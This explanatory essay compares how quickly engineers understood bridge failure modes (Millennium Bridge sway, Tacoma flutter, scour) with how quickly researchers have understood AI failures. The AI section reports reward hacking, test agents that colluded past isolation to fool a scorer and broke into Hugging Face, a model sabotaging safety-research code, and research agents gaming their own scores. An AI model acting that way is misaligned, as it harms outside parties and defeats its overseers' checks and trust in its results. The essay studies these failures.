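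The engineers chose to increase the damping instead. They installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers by forcing a piston through fluid. Neighbouring parts of the deck move very little relative to each other, so most of these dampers sit between V-shaped steel frames that add up the movement over 16 m of deck. The engineers also added more than 50 tuned mass dampers, which are weights of 1 to 3 tonnes on springs. The weights move in time with the bridge and absorb energy from it. Most of these dampers act vertically. Arup fitted them as a precaution, having seen no vertical problem.

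Arup aimed to raise the sideways damping from 1% or less to between 15% and 20%. Since the critical number N is proportional to the damping ratio ζ, a ratio of 15% would raise N for the north span from 73 to about 1,460, twice as many people as the span can hold. The middle span needed more damping because its frequency is lower. Arup designed for two people per square metre, compared with at most 1.5 on opening day.

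Two thousand people walked across the repaired bridge three times on 30 January 2002, each time at a different speed. The measured accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits. The bridge reopened in February 2002, 20 months after it closed.

### Walkers falling into step

Arup's explanation was that a small chance movement of the deck makes it more comfortable to walk in time with the sway. People who do so push together, the deck moves further, and more people fall into step. Strogatz and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, based on one that scientists use for fireflies flashing in unison. Each walker in the model has a preferred pace, and the moving deck shifts the timing of each step by an amount that grows with the sway. In a small crowd the steps stay random. The bridge starts to sway when the number of walkers exceeds

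N = (4ζ/π) × K/(GCP)

K is the stiffness of the bridge, G is the greatest sideways push of one walker, and P measures how many people prefer a pace close to the bridge's frequency. C measures how strongly the sway shifts the timing of people's steps.

The formula gives a critical number of 148 walkers for the north span, but this is weak evidence for the theory because Strogatz and colleagues chose the value of C, which nobody had measured, to fit the crowd test. The model's other results are better evidence. It gives about the right size of sway and reproduces Arup's finding that the walkers' push grows in proportion to deck speed. Near the critical number, however, the simulated sway takes two to three times as long to build up as the real sway did.

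A well-known video from opening day shows people rocking from side to side together. Belykh and colleagues object that it shows their heads and shoulders, not their feet, and say they know of no footage in which the feet land in time. Anyone keeping their balance on a swaying deck will rock with it, however they step. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) also notes that people on the bridge repeatedly moved in and out of time with its sway.

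### Walkers keeping their balance

The physicist Brian Josephson proposed another explanation four days after the opening. He wrote that walkers trying to keep their balance made the bridge sway more, much as people standing up together in a small boat make it rock, and that the problem had little to do with walking in step.

John Macdonald, an engineer at the University of Bristol, developed this idea in *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* (2009). He had measured the sway of Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge under crowds leaving a balloon festival in 2003. The bridge swayed at 0.53 and 0.77 Hz at the same time, and neither frequency matched the average walking pace. Macdonald therefore modelled each walker as an upside-down pendulum balanced on one stiff leg. In this model, walkers stay upright mainly by choosing where to put the next foot.

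An example with two walkers shows how this can increase the sway. If each weighs 75 kg, has legs 1.2 m long and stands on a foot 50 mm to one side of the body, one on the left foot and the other on the right, each pushes outwards on the deck with about 31 N and the pushes cancel. If the deck then moves 10 mm to the left before their bodies can follow, the first walker's foot is 60 mm out and pushes left with 37 N, while the second's is 40 mm out and pushes right with 25 N. Together they push the deck with 12 N in the direction it is already moving, although they are not in step.

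Treadmill tests have confirmed that a walker takes energy out of the sway at some combinations of walking pace and bridge frequency. But Belykh and colleagues calculated that walkers add energy on average over a wide range of frequencies.

They then simulated the north span with up to 275 people, added one at a time, using three models of walking. In one model the walkers could not change the timing of their steps, in another they could change it slightly, and in the third they fell into step easily. In all three, the sway began to grow rapidly when the walkers had cancelled the bridge's damping, and any walkers who fell into step did so after that.

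The simulations leave some doubt, partly because their damping works out at about 2%, well over twice Strogatz and colleagues' figure for the same span. The order of events is therefore more informative than the exact number of walkers. The result also depends on how people balance. Walkers who respond to their speed relative to the solid ground add energy to the bridge, while those who respond to their speed relative to the deck remove it. Laboratory tests provide only limited evidence for the first kind.

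The balance explanation still fits the start of the sway better than the idea that walkers fell into step. Arup's tests found no lower limit to the frequencies that walkers can excite, and the middle span swayed at 0.49 Hz on opening day. People would have had to walk at about half their normal pace to step in time with that. Low and Burnton describe them as following a snaking path, as people do on a ship. Falling into step may well have made the sway worse once it was large.

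The disagreement over whether walkers must fall into step matters for new bridges. If they must, a designer could argue that a bridge with a frequency of 0.4 Hz needs no dampers, because nobody walks that slowly. Belykh and colleagues call this kind of reasoning potentially dangerous. The disagreement did not affect the repair in London, because both explanations involve a push that grows with the speed of the deck, and Arup had measured that push directly.

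### A repair before an agreed theory

Apart from vaguer reports from the 1950s, the first sign of this failure mode came from the Erlach footbridge in 1972. The theory and the rule both date from 2001. That year Arup published a way to predict the critical crowd size, although it relies on a measured force, as Scanlan's theory of flutter does. A British highways standard from the same year gave 1.5 Hz as the upper limit for sideways vibration caused by walkers, though Low and Burnton knew of no basis for the figure.

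Both delays were therefore 29 years, nearly all of which passed before the Millennium Bridge opened. After the opening, Arup took 17 months to publish its results and 20 to reopen the bridge. The argument over the cause has lasted much longer. In *London bridges wobble and sway* (2010), Feldman asked whether physics teachers were teaching the wrong explanation, as they had for Tacoma. In 2025, *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still attributed the sway to people falling into step.

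## How many decades each failure mode took to be understood

British engineers had a rule for wind loads two years after the Tay Bridge fell, but the United States had no general rule against fracture in bridges until 136 years after the first fatigue tests. The delays differ partly because some failure modes are harder to understand, but they also depend heavily on which dates one compares.

### Three delays for each case

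The table lists the dates from the seven cases and gives three delays in years. The delay from first sign to rule is the whole period in which alert engineers could have guarded against the failure. The delay from collapse to rule shows how long engineers took to react once they could no longer overlook the problem, and the delay from theory to rule shows how long a published theory took to reach ordinary designers. A minus sign means the rule came before the theory.

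| Case | First sign | Theory | Collapse | Rule | Sign to rule | Collapse to rule | Theory to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee (sideways buckling of a girder) | 1847 | 1905 | 1847 | 1923 | 76 | 76 | 18 |
| Tay (wind load) | 1879 | 1961 | 1879 | 1881 | 2 | 2 | −80 |
| Quebec (buckling of latticed columns) | 1907 | 1891 | 1907 | 1910 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Tacoma Narrows (flutter) | 1836 | 1971 | 1940 | 1950 | 114 | 10 | −21 |
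| Silver Bridge (fatigue and fracture) | 1837 | 1963 | 1967 | 1973 | 136 | 6 | 10 |
| Box girders (buckling of thin plates) | 1969 | 1973 | 1969 | 1973 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Millennium Bridge (sway caused by walkers) | 1972 | 2001 | 2000 | 2001 | 29 | 1 | 0 |

The dates 1905, 1910 and 1950 are approximate, and the Millennium Bridge closed but did not collapse. The median delay is 29 years from first sign to rule, 4 years from collapse to rule and zero from theory to rule. If understanding a failure mode means being able to predict it, the relevant delay is from first sign to theory, which has a median of 58 years. Quebec's columns are the only case in which the theory came before the first sign.

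The dates of the first signs are the least certain. For the box girders, the delay from first sign to rule grows from 4 years to nearly 130 if Fairbairn's wrinkled models of the 1840s count as the first sign. For the Tay, it grows from 2 years to 122 if Smeaton's table of wind pressures counts. For Quebec, it grows from 3 years to about 30 if the column tests of the late 1870s count. Together, these three changes raise the median delay from 29 years to 114.

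Historians usually find the first sign of a failure mode by working backwards from a disaster, when they already know what to look for. An engineer reading about Brighton's pier in 1900 did not have that hindsight. Counting the delay from the earliest sign therefore makes the profession look slower than it was, while counting from the collapse makes it look faster because it leaves out the years when nobody acted on a warning.

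The date of a rule also depends on what counts as a rule. Engineers stopped building long trussed cast-iron girders within about three years of the Dee collapse, long before sideways buckling appeared in any code. If that change in practice counts as a rule, every delay from collapse to rule is between 1 and 10 years.

New design rules often leave older bridges unchanged. In 1980 a ship knocked down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, and according to Transportation for America, designers then made new bridges better able to withstand such damage. The Key Bridge in Baltimore, which dated from 1977, fell when a container ship hit it in 2024. A year later the NTSB asked for new checks of the collision risk at 68 bridges in 19 states.

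### What designers lacked

The designers of the Dee, Tacoma Narrows and Silver bridges had no theory that they could have used to predict the failures. The Millennium Bridge belongs in this group too, although its engineers, Arup, mainly lacked a measurement of how hard walkers push on the deck. A test could have taken the place of a theory for the Tacoma Narrows and Millennium bridges.

Much of the theory needed to understand the Quebec Bridge and box girder failures had already been published, but it was not yet in the textbooks and guidance that designers used.

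Bouch could have designed the Tay Bridge adequately for wind by using a conservative rule, without any new theory. The wind allowance that American and French engineers already used would have required much stronger piers.

Conservative measures can also protect bridges from failures that theory doesn't yet explain. Roebling's stiff decks protected his bridges against flutter, and spare bars in the Silver Bridge's chains might have protected it against fracture. But such measures require extra material, and a designer who doesn't know the reason for one may remove it to save money, as happened with the stiff decks.

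### A collapse about every thirty years

In 1977 Paul Sibly completed a doctoral thesis at the University of London on failures that happen when designers extend an existing method to a new situation. He studied the Dee, Tay, Quebec and Tacoma collapses. In a paper published the same year, he and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, pointed out that these collapses had happened at roughly equal intervals. If the box-girder failures are included and dated to 1970, the gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years.

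Sibly and Walker attributed the failures to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", as Petroski quotes them in American Scientist, rather than to engineers skimping on strength. While a method kept succeeding, engineers forgot what it was based on and where it ceased to be valid, and eventually a designer extended it too far. Brady describes the mechanical side of their argument, in which some factor hardly affected strength or stability in the early, smaller examples of a bridge type but became decisive as the bridges grew.

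The approval of the Dee Bridge in 1846 shows how a run of successes can replace analysis. The government inspector disliked trussed iron girders, but he virtually admitted that he passed the bridge because so many others seemed to be working. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge shows the effect of changing a design's proportions. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 lb per foot, compared with 31,000 lb for the George Washington Bridge, which had stood without trouble since 1931. Sibly and Walker found warnings before each of the failures. Before Tacoma, for example, wind had caused potentially destructive oscillations in the Thousand Islands Bridge.

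They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for a "communication gap" to open between one generation of engineers and the next. By Brady's account, they offered the interval as a subject for discussion, not as a serious observation, and accepted that it could be a coincidence.

Most of the cases fit the idea that designers extended a method too far. The Tay Bridge fits it least well, because none of its spans was longer than those engineers had already built. There is less evidence that designers forgot what earlier engineers knew. Engineers who built suspension bridges before Tacoma Narrows had clearly known of the danger and guarded against it, but Stephenson could not have forgotten the load at which a cast-iron girder buckles sideways, because nobody yet knew it.

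A gap between generations also would not explain why failures of different bridge types should follow one another at regular intervals. It would explain failures about thirty years after each type came into use, but the actual periods vary. Trussed iron girders had carried trains for about 17 years when the Dee Bridge fell, and the Forth Bridge was 17 years old when its successor at Quebec collapsed. Engineers had used deflection theory for large suspension bridges for 31 years before Tacoma, and welded box girders for 20 to 25 years before Vienna.

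Rapid change may be a better explanation than the turnover of generations. According to *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, engineers seem to have paid least attention to past failures during long periods of fast technical progress, such as the one from the 1840s to the 1930s.

### Testing the thirty-year pattern

Gaps this regular would be unlikely by chance. If the first collapse is in 1847, the last is in 1970, and three more happen at random in the 123 years between them, the chance that all four gaps are between 28 and 33 years is about 1 in 4,000.

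That looks like strong evidence of a real cycle, but it assumes that there were only three collapses to choose from. If there are n of them, the number of possible sets of three is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

Thirty collapses can form 4,060 sets of three, and on average about one of those sets would be this regular by luck. Far more than thirty bridges collapsed in the period. Sibly and Walker chose their cases for the kind of failure, not the dates, so this doesn't prove that the pattern is an accident, but the result does depend on which collapses belong on the list.

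One candidate for a list of new behaviours is the railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, which fell under a train on 29 December 1876. Aldrich (1999), in *Engineering Success and Disaster*, puts the deaths at 89, more than at the Tay. The bridge's top chord had a factor of safety of only 1.6, when good practice required at least 5. The chord also consisted of five unconnected beams, so it had little sideways strength. Theodore Cooper wrote that the failure "has taught us nothing that we did not know before", and on that view Ashtabula doesn't belong on the list. Yet Cooper later approved the Quebec chord, which had four weakly connected ribs.

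Other omissions are harder to defend. The Brighton Chain Pier in 1836, the welded bridge at Hasselt in 1938 and the Silver Bridge in 1967 all failed in ways their designers had not considered. Adding these three makes the gaps between failures 11, 32, 28, 31, 2, 27 and 3 years. A defender of the cycle could still group neighbouring dates into clusters about thirty years apart, but clusters of some kind are easy to find among so few events.

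Forecasts are a fairer test, because the forecaster cannot choose the cases in advance. In the early 1990s Petroski suggested that a major failure might occur around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. The cables on several of these bridges were shaking unexpectedly, especially in rain. On China's Dongting Lake Bridge, cables 10 inches thick swung up to 4 ft. Engineers fitted ties, dampers and spiral ridges that break up the trickles of rainwater, and by 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed catastrophically.

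Petroski decided instead that the swaying footbridges in Paris and London had fulfilled the forecast. This is generous, since they were a different type of bridge and neither fell. He was stricter about the Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis, whose collapse in 2007 killed 13 people. He excluded it because the cause was undersized gusset plates (the plates that join the bars of a truss), which involved no new behaviour. Both decisions follow Sibly and Walker's definition, but a forecast is hard to prove wrong if its author can decide afterwards what counts. The next forecast is for about 2030, and Petroski again considers cable-stayed bridges the most likely type.

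Engineers noticed the unfamiliar shaking of the cables and brought it under control before a bridge collapsed. By contrast, every bridge in the table of delays either fell or had to close. But Petroski thought that engineers had learned to damp the vibrations without fully understanding them, and that a danger might remain.

Pinsdorf (1997), in *Engineering Dreams Into Disaster*, reports that Robert Scanlan, who developed the theory of bridge flutter, dismissed the idea of a thirty-year cycle. Scanlan said in 1996 that engineers avoid major catastrophes because they "look at things over and over and over again". His explanation doesn't address the dates, and four years later the Millennium Bridge swayed on its opening day. How the cases were selected is a stronger objection to the cycle than Scanlan's confidence in his profession.

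No well-known collapse since 2018 seems to have revealed a new behaviour. Corroded steel was the main cause at Genoa in 2018 and at Nanfang'ao in Taiwan in 2019. Faulty construction brought down a metro overpass in Mexico City in 2021, and a footbridge with worn cables fell under a crowd at Morbi in India in 2022. The British engineer Richard Fish uses all four as case studies in *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt* (2025). He notes that people ignored plainly visible warning signs before a partly built footbridge fell in Miami in 2018, and he argues that no bridge collapse should count as unforeseeable. That is too strong for the older cases in which no theory existed, but it fits these recent ones. A new behaviour could still be hidden among lesser-known failures, as flutter was for a century after Brighton.

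### What usually brings bridges down

Most bridge failures have causes that engineers have known about for a very long time. The most common is scour, in which fast water washes away the riverbed around a bridge's foundations. In 1976 the British engineer D. W. Smith surveyed 143 bridge failures since 1847 and attributed nearly half of them to floods and moving foundations.

*Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (Wardhana and Hadipriono, 2003) covers just over 500 failures between 1989 and 2000. The study counted anything from a collapse to damage serious enough to close the bridge as a failure, according to KPBS's *Study answers question of why bridges collapse* (2007). Floods and scour caused almost 53% of the failures, and the great floods of 1993 raised that share. Overloading and collisions with trucks, ships and trains caused another 20%. Floods and other water damage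 also account for about half of the failures in the database used for the more recent *Review of Hydraulic Bridge Failures*.

These surveys don't give a separate figure for unknown behaviour, which an investigator would probably record as a design fault. In Wardhana and Hadipriono's data, causes other than water, overload and collision account for about 27% of failures. That 27% also includes bad workmanship, poor materials and neglected maintenance, so the share due to unknown behaviour must be much smaller.

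In an earlier survey, *Analysis of Events in Recent Structural Failures* (1985), Hadipriono did attribute a significant number of failures to designers' ignorance of how prestressed concrete members slowly shorten, both under load (creep) and as they dry (shrinkage). The survey covered nearly 150 collapses and cases of serious damage around the world, and more than a third of the structures were bridges. Creep and shrinkage usually cause sagging and cracking over many years, so they are less likely than flutter or buckling to become famous.

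Failures from unfamiliar behaviour are rare, but some have been very deadly. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* gives 76 deaths and 161 injuries for Wardhana and Hadipriono's 503 failures. The seven cases in the table, counting all four box girders, killed at least 236 people, about three times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because deadlier failures are more likely to become famous. Still, designers usually encounter new behaviour when they build unusually large bridges, which carry more people and need more workers.

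The surveys may also miss failures during construction. The American figures rely on state transport departments, which mainly track bridges open to traffic. According to Engineers Ireland, at least 386 of the 503 bridges failed in service and only 8 during construction. The Quebec Bridge and all the box girders, however, were unfinished when they failed. The German engineer Joachim Scheer collected at least 440 cases for his book *Failed Bridges* and found that a high proportion of the failures he knew of had happened during construction.

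Scheer also wrote that more detailed calculation could have prevented hardly any of the failures he analysed. He thought a bridge usually falls because its designers never considered some possibility, or because somebody was extremely rash. This view is compatible with Sibly and Walker's explanation. For example, a more exact calculation of steady loads would not have saved the Tacoma bridge.

Inspectors may understand a danger without being able to tell which bridges it will destroy. Wirkijowski and Moon (2020), in *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data*, traced the last inspection records of 125 bridges in three American states that later failed because of water. Inspectors had rated only 18% of them as critically exposed to scour and had put 25% in the safest group. Another 26% had never been assessed for scour.

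A flood need not be extreme to cause a failure. JBA Trust's *Flood and scour failure at railway assets 1846 to 2013* (2016) found 138 flood-related failures of railway bridges and culverts in the United Kingdom. Each year, there is about a 41% chance that a flood destroys or damages at least one of these structures. Three of the four recent incidents for which the researchers could rate the severity of the flood or rainfall happened in fairly minor floods.

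### Collapse rates since the 1870s

By most contemporary accounts, American railways had many more bridge accidents than British ones in the 1870s, although the Board of Trade had no British figures for comparison. One popular history says that about forty bridges a year collapsed in that decade, a quarter of all those built, and about twenty a year in the 1880s. The one-quarter figure is hard to believe, because Cooper estimated in 1889 that American railways alone had nearly 40,000 bridges more than 20 ft long, and forty collapses a year for ten years would be only about 1% of that number.

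Aldrich combined Cooper's estimate with a list of accidents kept by Charles Stowell, New York State's bridge engineer. In 1888 and 1889, about one in 4,445 iron bridges (five or six bridges) and one in 726 wooden bridges (21 bridges) failed each year. These rates understate total bridge failures because Stowell left out washouts and fires that did not involve a train.

Few of these bridges fell simply because they were too weak for the train. Many failed for other reasons, such as rotting wood or a derailed train knocking out part of the truss. Aldrich blames cheap construction and poor management more than engineering errors. Locomotives on the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad grew from 10.5 tons in 1835 to 52.6 tons in 1873 and about 80 tons in the 1890s, while railways kept using bridges designed for lighter trains. This may have been rational. According to one railway engineer's figures, building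 short bridges strong enough for future trains would have paid off at an interest rate of 5%, but mostly not at 8%.

In 25 years of records from one state's transport department, an average of 1 in 4,700 modern bridges failed each year, with a plausible range from 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 2,700. This is only slightly lower than the rate for iron railway bridges in the 1880s, but the modern figure includes floods in which no vehicle was on the bridge, whereas Stowell left out the equivalent railway accidents. If water causes half of all modern failures, the rate for all other causes is roughly 1 in 9,400, about half the iron bridges' rate. This comparison is rough because the two sets of bridges differ in many other ways.

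The fall in deaths is clearer. The Ashtabula collapse alone killed more people than all the failures that Wardhana and Hadipriono found over twelve years. Safer bridges explain only part of the improvement, because trains put many passengers on one span at once and stoves in the wooden carriages set fire to the wreck.

It is also uncertain whether failure rates are still falling. Wirkijowski and Moon cite an analysis of American records which found that newer design rules had not significantly reduced the failure rate, and that no period of construction had produced especially vulnerable bridges. Fish believes that collapses are becoming more frequent worldwide and will become even more frequent before the trend improves. The American database cannot settle the question because it relies on a voluntary questionnaire sent to states every four years. Some states have reported no new failures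 when other published work had already documented collapses on their roads.

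## How quickly failures in AI systems have been understood so far

The first sign, theory date and rule date used for bridges can also measure how quickly researchers have come to understand failures in AI systems. Most modern systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs on examples or tasks score well. No engineer chooses each number, so nobody can work through them to predict what the network will do in a new situation, the way an engineer works along a truss.

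Three failure modes have good enough records to date: adversarial examples, reward hacking and emergent misalignment.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into categories such as "truck" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network choose a particular wrong category. In one test, they got a leading classifier to label a series of pictures "ostrich" with changes averaging less than 1% of the brightness range.

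Deliberately chosen changes of about 6% of the brightness range reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero, while random noise sixteen times as strong still left about half the digits correctly classified. The altered digits often fooled other networks too, even ones trained on different digits, so the fault was not specific to one network.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that much simpler linear classifiers have the same problem. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is 0.01 in size and an attacker may change each number by 0.03. If the changes are randomly up or down, they mostly cancel, and the total shifts by about 0.03 × 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.017. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to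 the sign of its weight, the total shifts by 0.92, which is 55 times as much. For the same reason, people walking in step push harder on a footbridge than people walking at random.

This explains how tiny changes add up, but not why different networks share the weakness. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help identify ordinary pictures but that a small change can wipe out. They trained a network on altered pictures, each labeled with the wrong answer the alteration was meant to produce, and the network still classified many unaltered pictures correctly.

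*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offered a different explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has room to keep separate, so they overlap. An attacker can slightly change many features that overlap with another one, and together these changes seriously disturb it. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks easier, and training against attacks reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect in a real image classifier, because nobody knows how to vary superposition there directly.

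*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes can too. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combined the two accounts. Training against attacks removes a network's non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. The origin of adversarial examples is still an open question.

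The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, where the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many networks and fitted the results with a formula:

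L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

L is the network's error, N is its size and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. The formula predicted the performance of networks that were not used to fit it. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to raise the best accuracy on attacked pictures from 71% to 74%. The formula also predicts a ceiling near 90%, and they estimated that reaching human performance would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years. People scored only about 90% in a small trial, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

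The record has hardly improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 networks on this test. The best correctly classified 75.28% of attacked pictures and 93.6% of unaltered ones. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. None of the 98 networks is more recent than 2024. Part of the reason is that researchers have turned to language models, which produce text. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is harder for these models because an attacker can type anything and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

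For small enough changes to a picture, a guarantee does exist. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues had a classifier vote on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added. If at least a fraction p of the votes go to one category, no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, R is 0.32. Spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, that is only about 1.5 steps out of 255, well below the 8 allowed in the usual test.

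### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used for training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that was supposed to learn to ride to a goal. They had rewarded it for moving closer but not penalised it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start.

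A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved how to avoid this particular mistake. The designer gives each position s a score Φ(s) for how promising it is, and each move from s to s′ earns a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the bonuses around a circle cancel exactly. Bonuses of this form never change which strategy is best, but they help only if the main reward is right in the first place.

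In 2016 OpenAI trained a system on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The system found a lagoon where its boat could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. That year Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that reward hacking would probably become more common as systems and their tasks grew more complex.

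In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined a proxy reward as "hackable" if some change of behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. They showed that if a system can choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures of them, practically every proxy that differs from the true reward is hackable. The result doesn't establish whether a particular system will find the hack.

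Another paper of 2022 came closer to prediction. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a much larger reward model in place of the human raters to find out when this goes wrong. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the smaller model rated highest, the true quality followed

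quality = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. Quality rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, although the smaller model's ratings keep improving. The constants α and β change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer can estimate them for other sizes. The formula doesn't apply to a system that looks for faults in the program that scores it.

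In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. During the testing, some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Flaws in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and these agents began working together to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

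Like the boat in 2016, the agents were pursuing a score, but this time they harmed an outside company. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it called often unreliable, and it did not establish what in the agents' training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough investigation would require outside researchers to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. Retraining the models without parts of that data would help further.

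### Emergent misalignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations it was not trained on. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an unexpected failure of alignment in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

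The model did not go wrong in this way when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have caused the damage. Before publishing, the group asked other researchers to judge a list of possible results, and these researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

In June, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation. They compared models' internal activity before and after similar training and found a pattern that was most active in the original model when it processed the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. They proposed that bad examples bring out a character that the model learned from its original training text and that behaves badly in general. Training on a few hundred good examples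 largely restored the model. In some cases the pattern became more active before ordinary tests detected any misbehaviour, so developers could use it as a warning.

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic, another AI developer, linked this failure to reward hacking. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, and sometimes tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This fits the explanation from June, because learning to cheat with permission is less likely to give a model a bad character. Developers can reduce emergent misalignment, but they still have to train and test a model to find out how badly a given set of examples will affect it.

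### An automated search for fixes

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study of whether AI agents could find such fixes themselves. It covered ten failures that existing tests can measure, including reward hacking, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

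A method's score on each test was the fraction of the possible improvement, from the untrained model's mark to a perfect one, that it achieved. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these scores, which drops sharply if any one score is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each failure, they also beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their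 ideas after seeing the scores and the humans could not. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

The agents were looking for ways to fix reward hacking, but a monitoring program detected cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent reward hacked by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

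In a separate experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. That early version closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released version.

The approach needs a test for the failure, so it cannot fix failures that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains last through further reinforcement learning, and the reward-hacking fix was for a model with only about two billion parameters. Like the masons' rules of proportion, the methods came from trial and error, and nobody knows how far beyond the tested model sizes they work.

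### Theory dates and rule dates for AI

| Failure mode | First sign | Theory | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | 2019, for very small changes to pictures | None in force |
| Reward hacking | 1998 | 1999 and 2022, for special cases | None |
| Emergent misalignment | 2025 | None | None |

The dates of the first signs are debatable here too. People were already disguising spam to get it past simple filters by 2004, for example, but the count in the table starts from the first result in deep networks.

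The theory dates for flutter and for sway caused by walkers both rest on formulas with measured coefficients, so needing such coefficients is not a fair reason to dismiss the AI formulas. Cohen's guarantee and Gao's curve do make predictions, but only for a small part of each problem. OpenAI could not have used any theory to predict that its agents would attack another company to learn about a scorer. Researchers proposed a mechanism for emergent misalignment within four months, far faster than for most of the bridge failures, but they cannot yet use it to calculate the damage before training a model.

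Without such theories, developers combine several imperfect safeguards. Dung and Mai (2026) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten safeguards each have a one in ten chance of failing, and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is still one in ten. Similarly, spare bars in a bridge chain add little protection if every bar is cracked. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many of their weaknesses.

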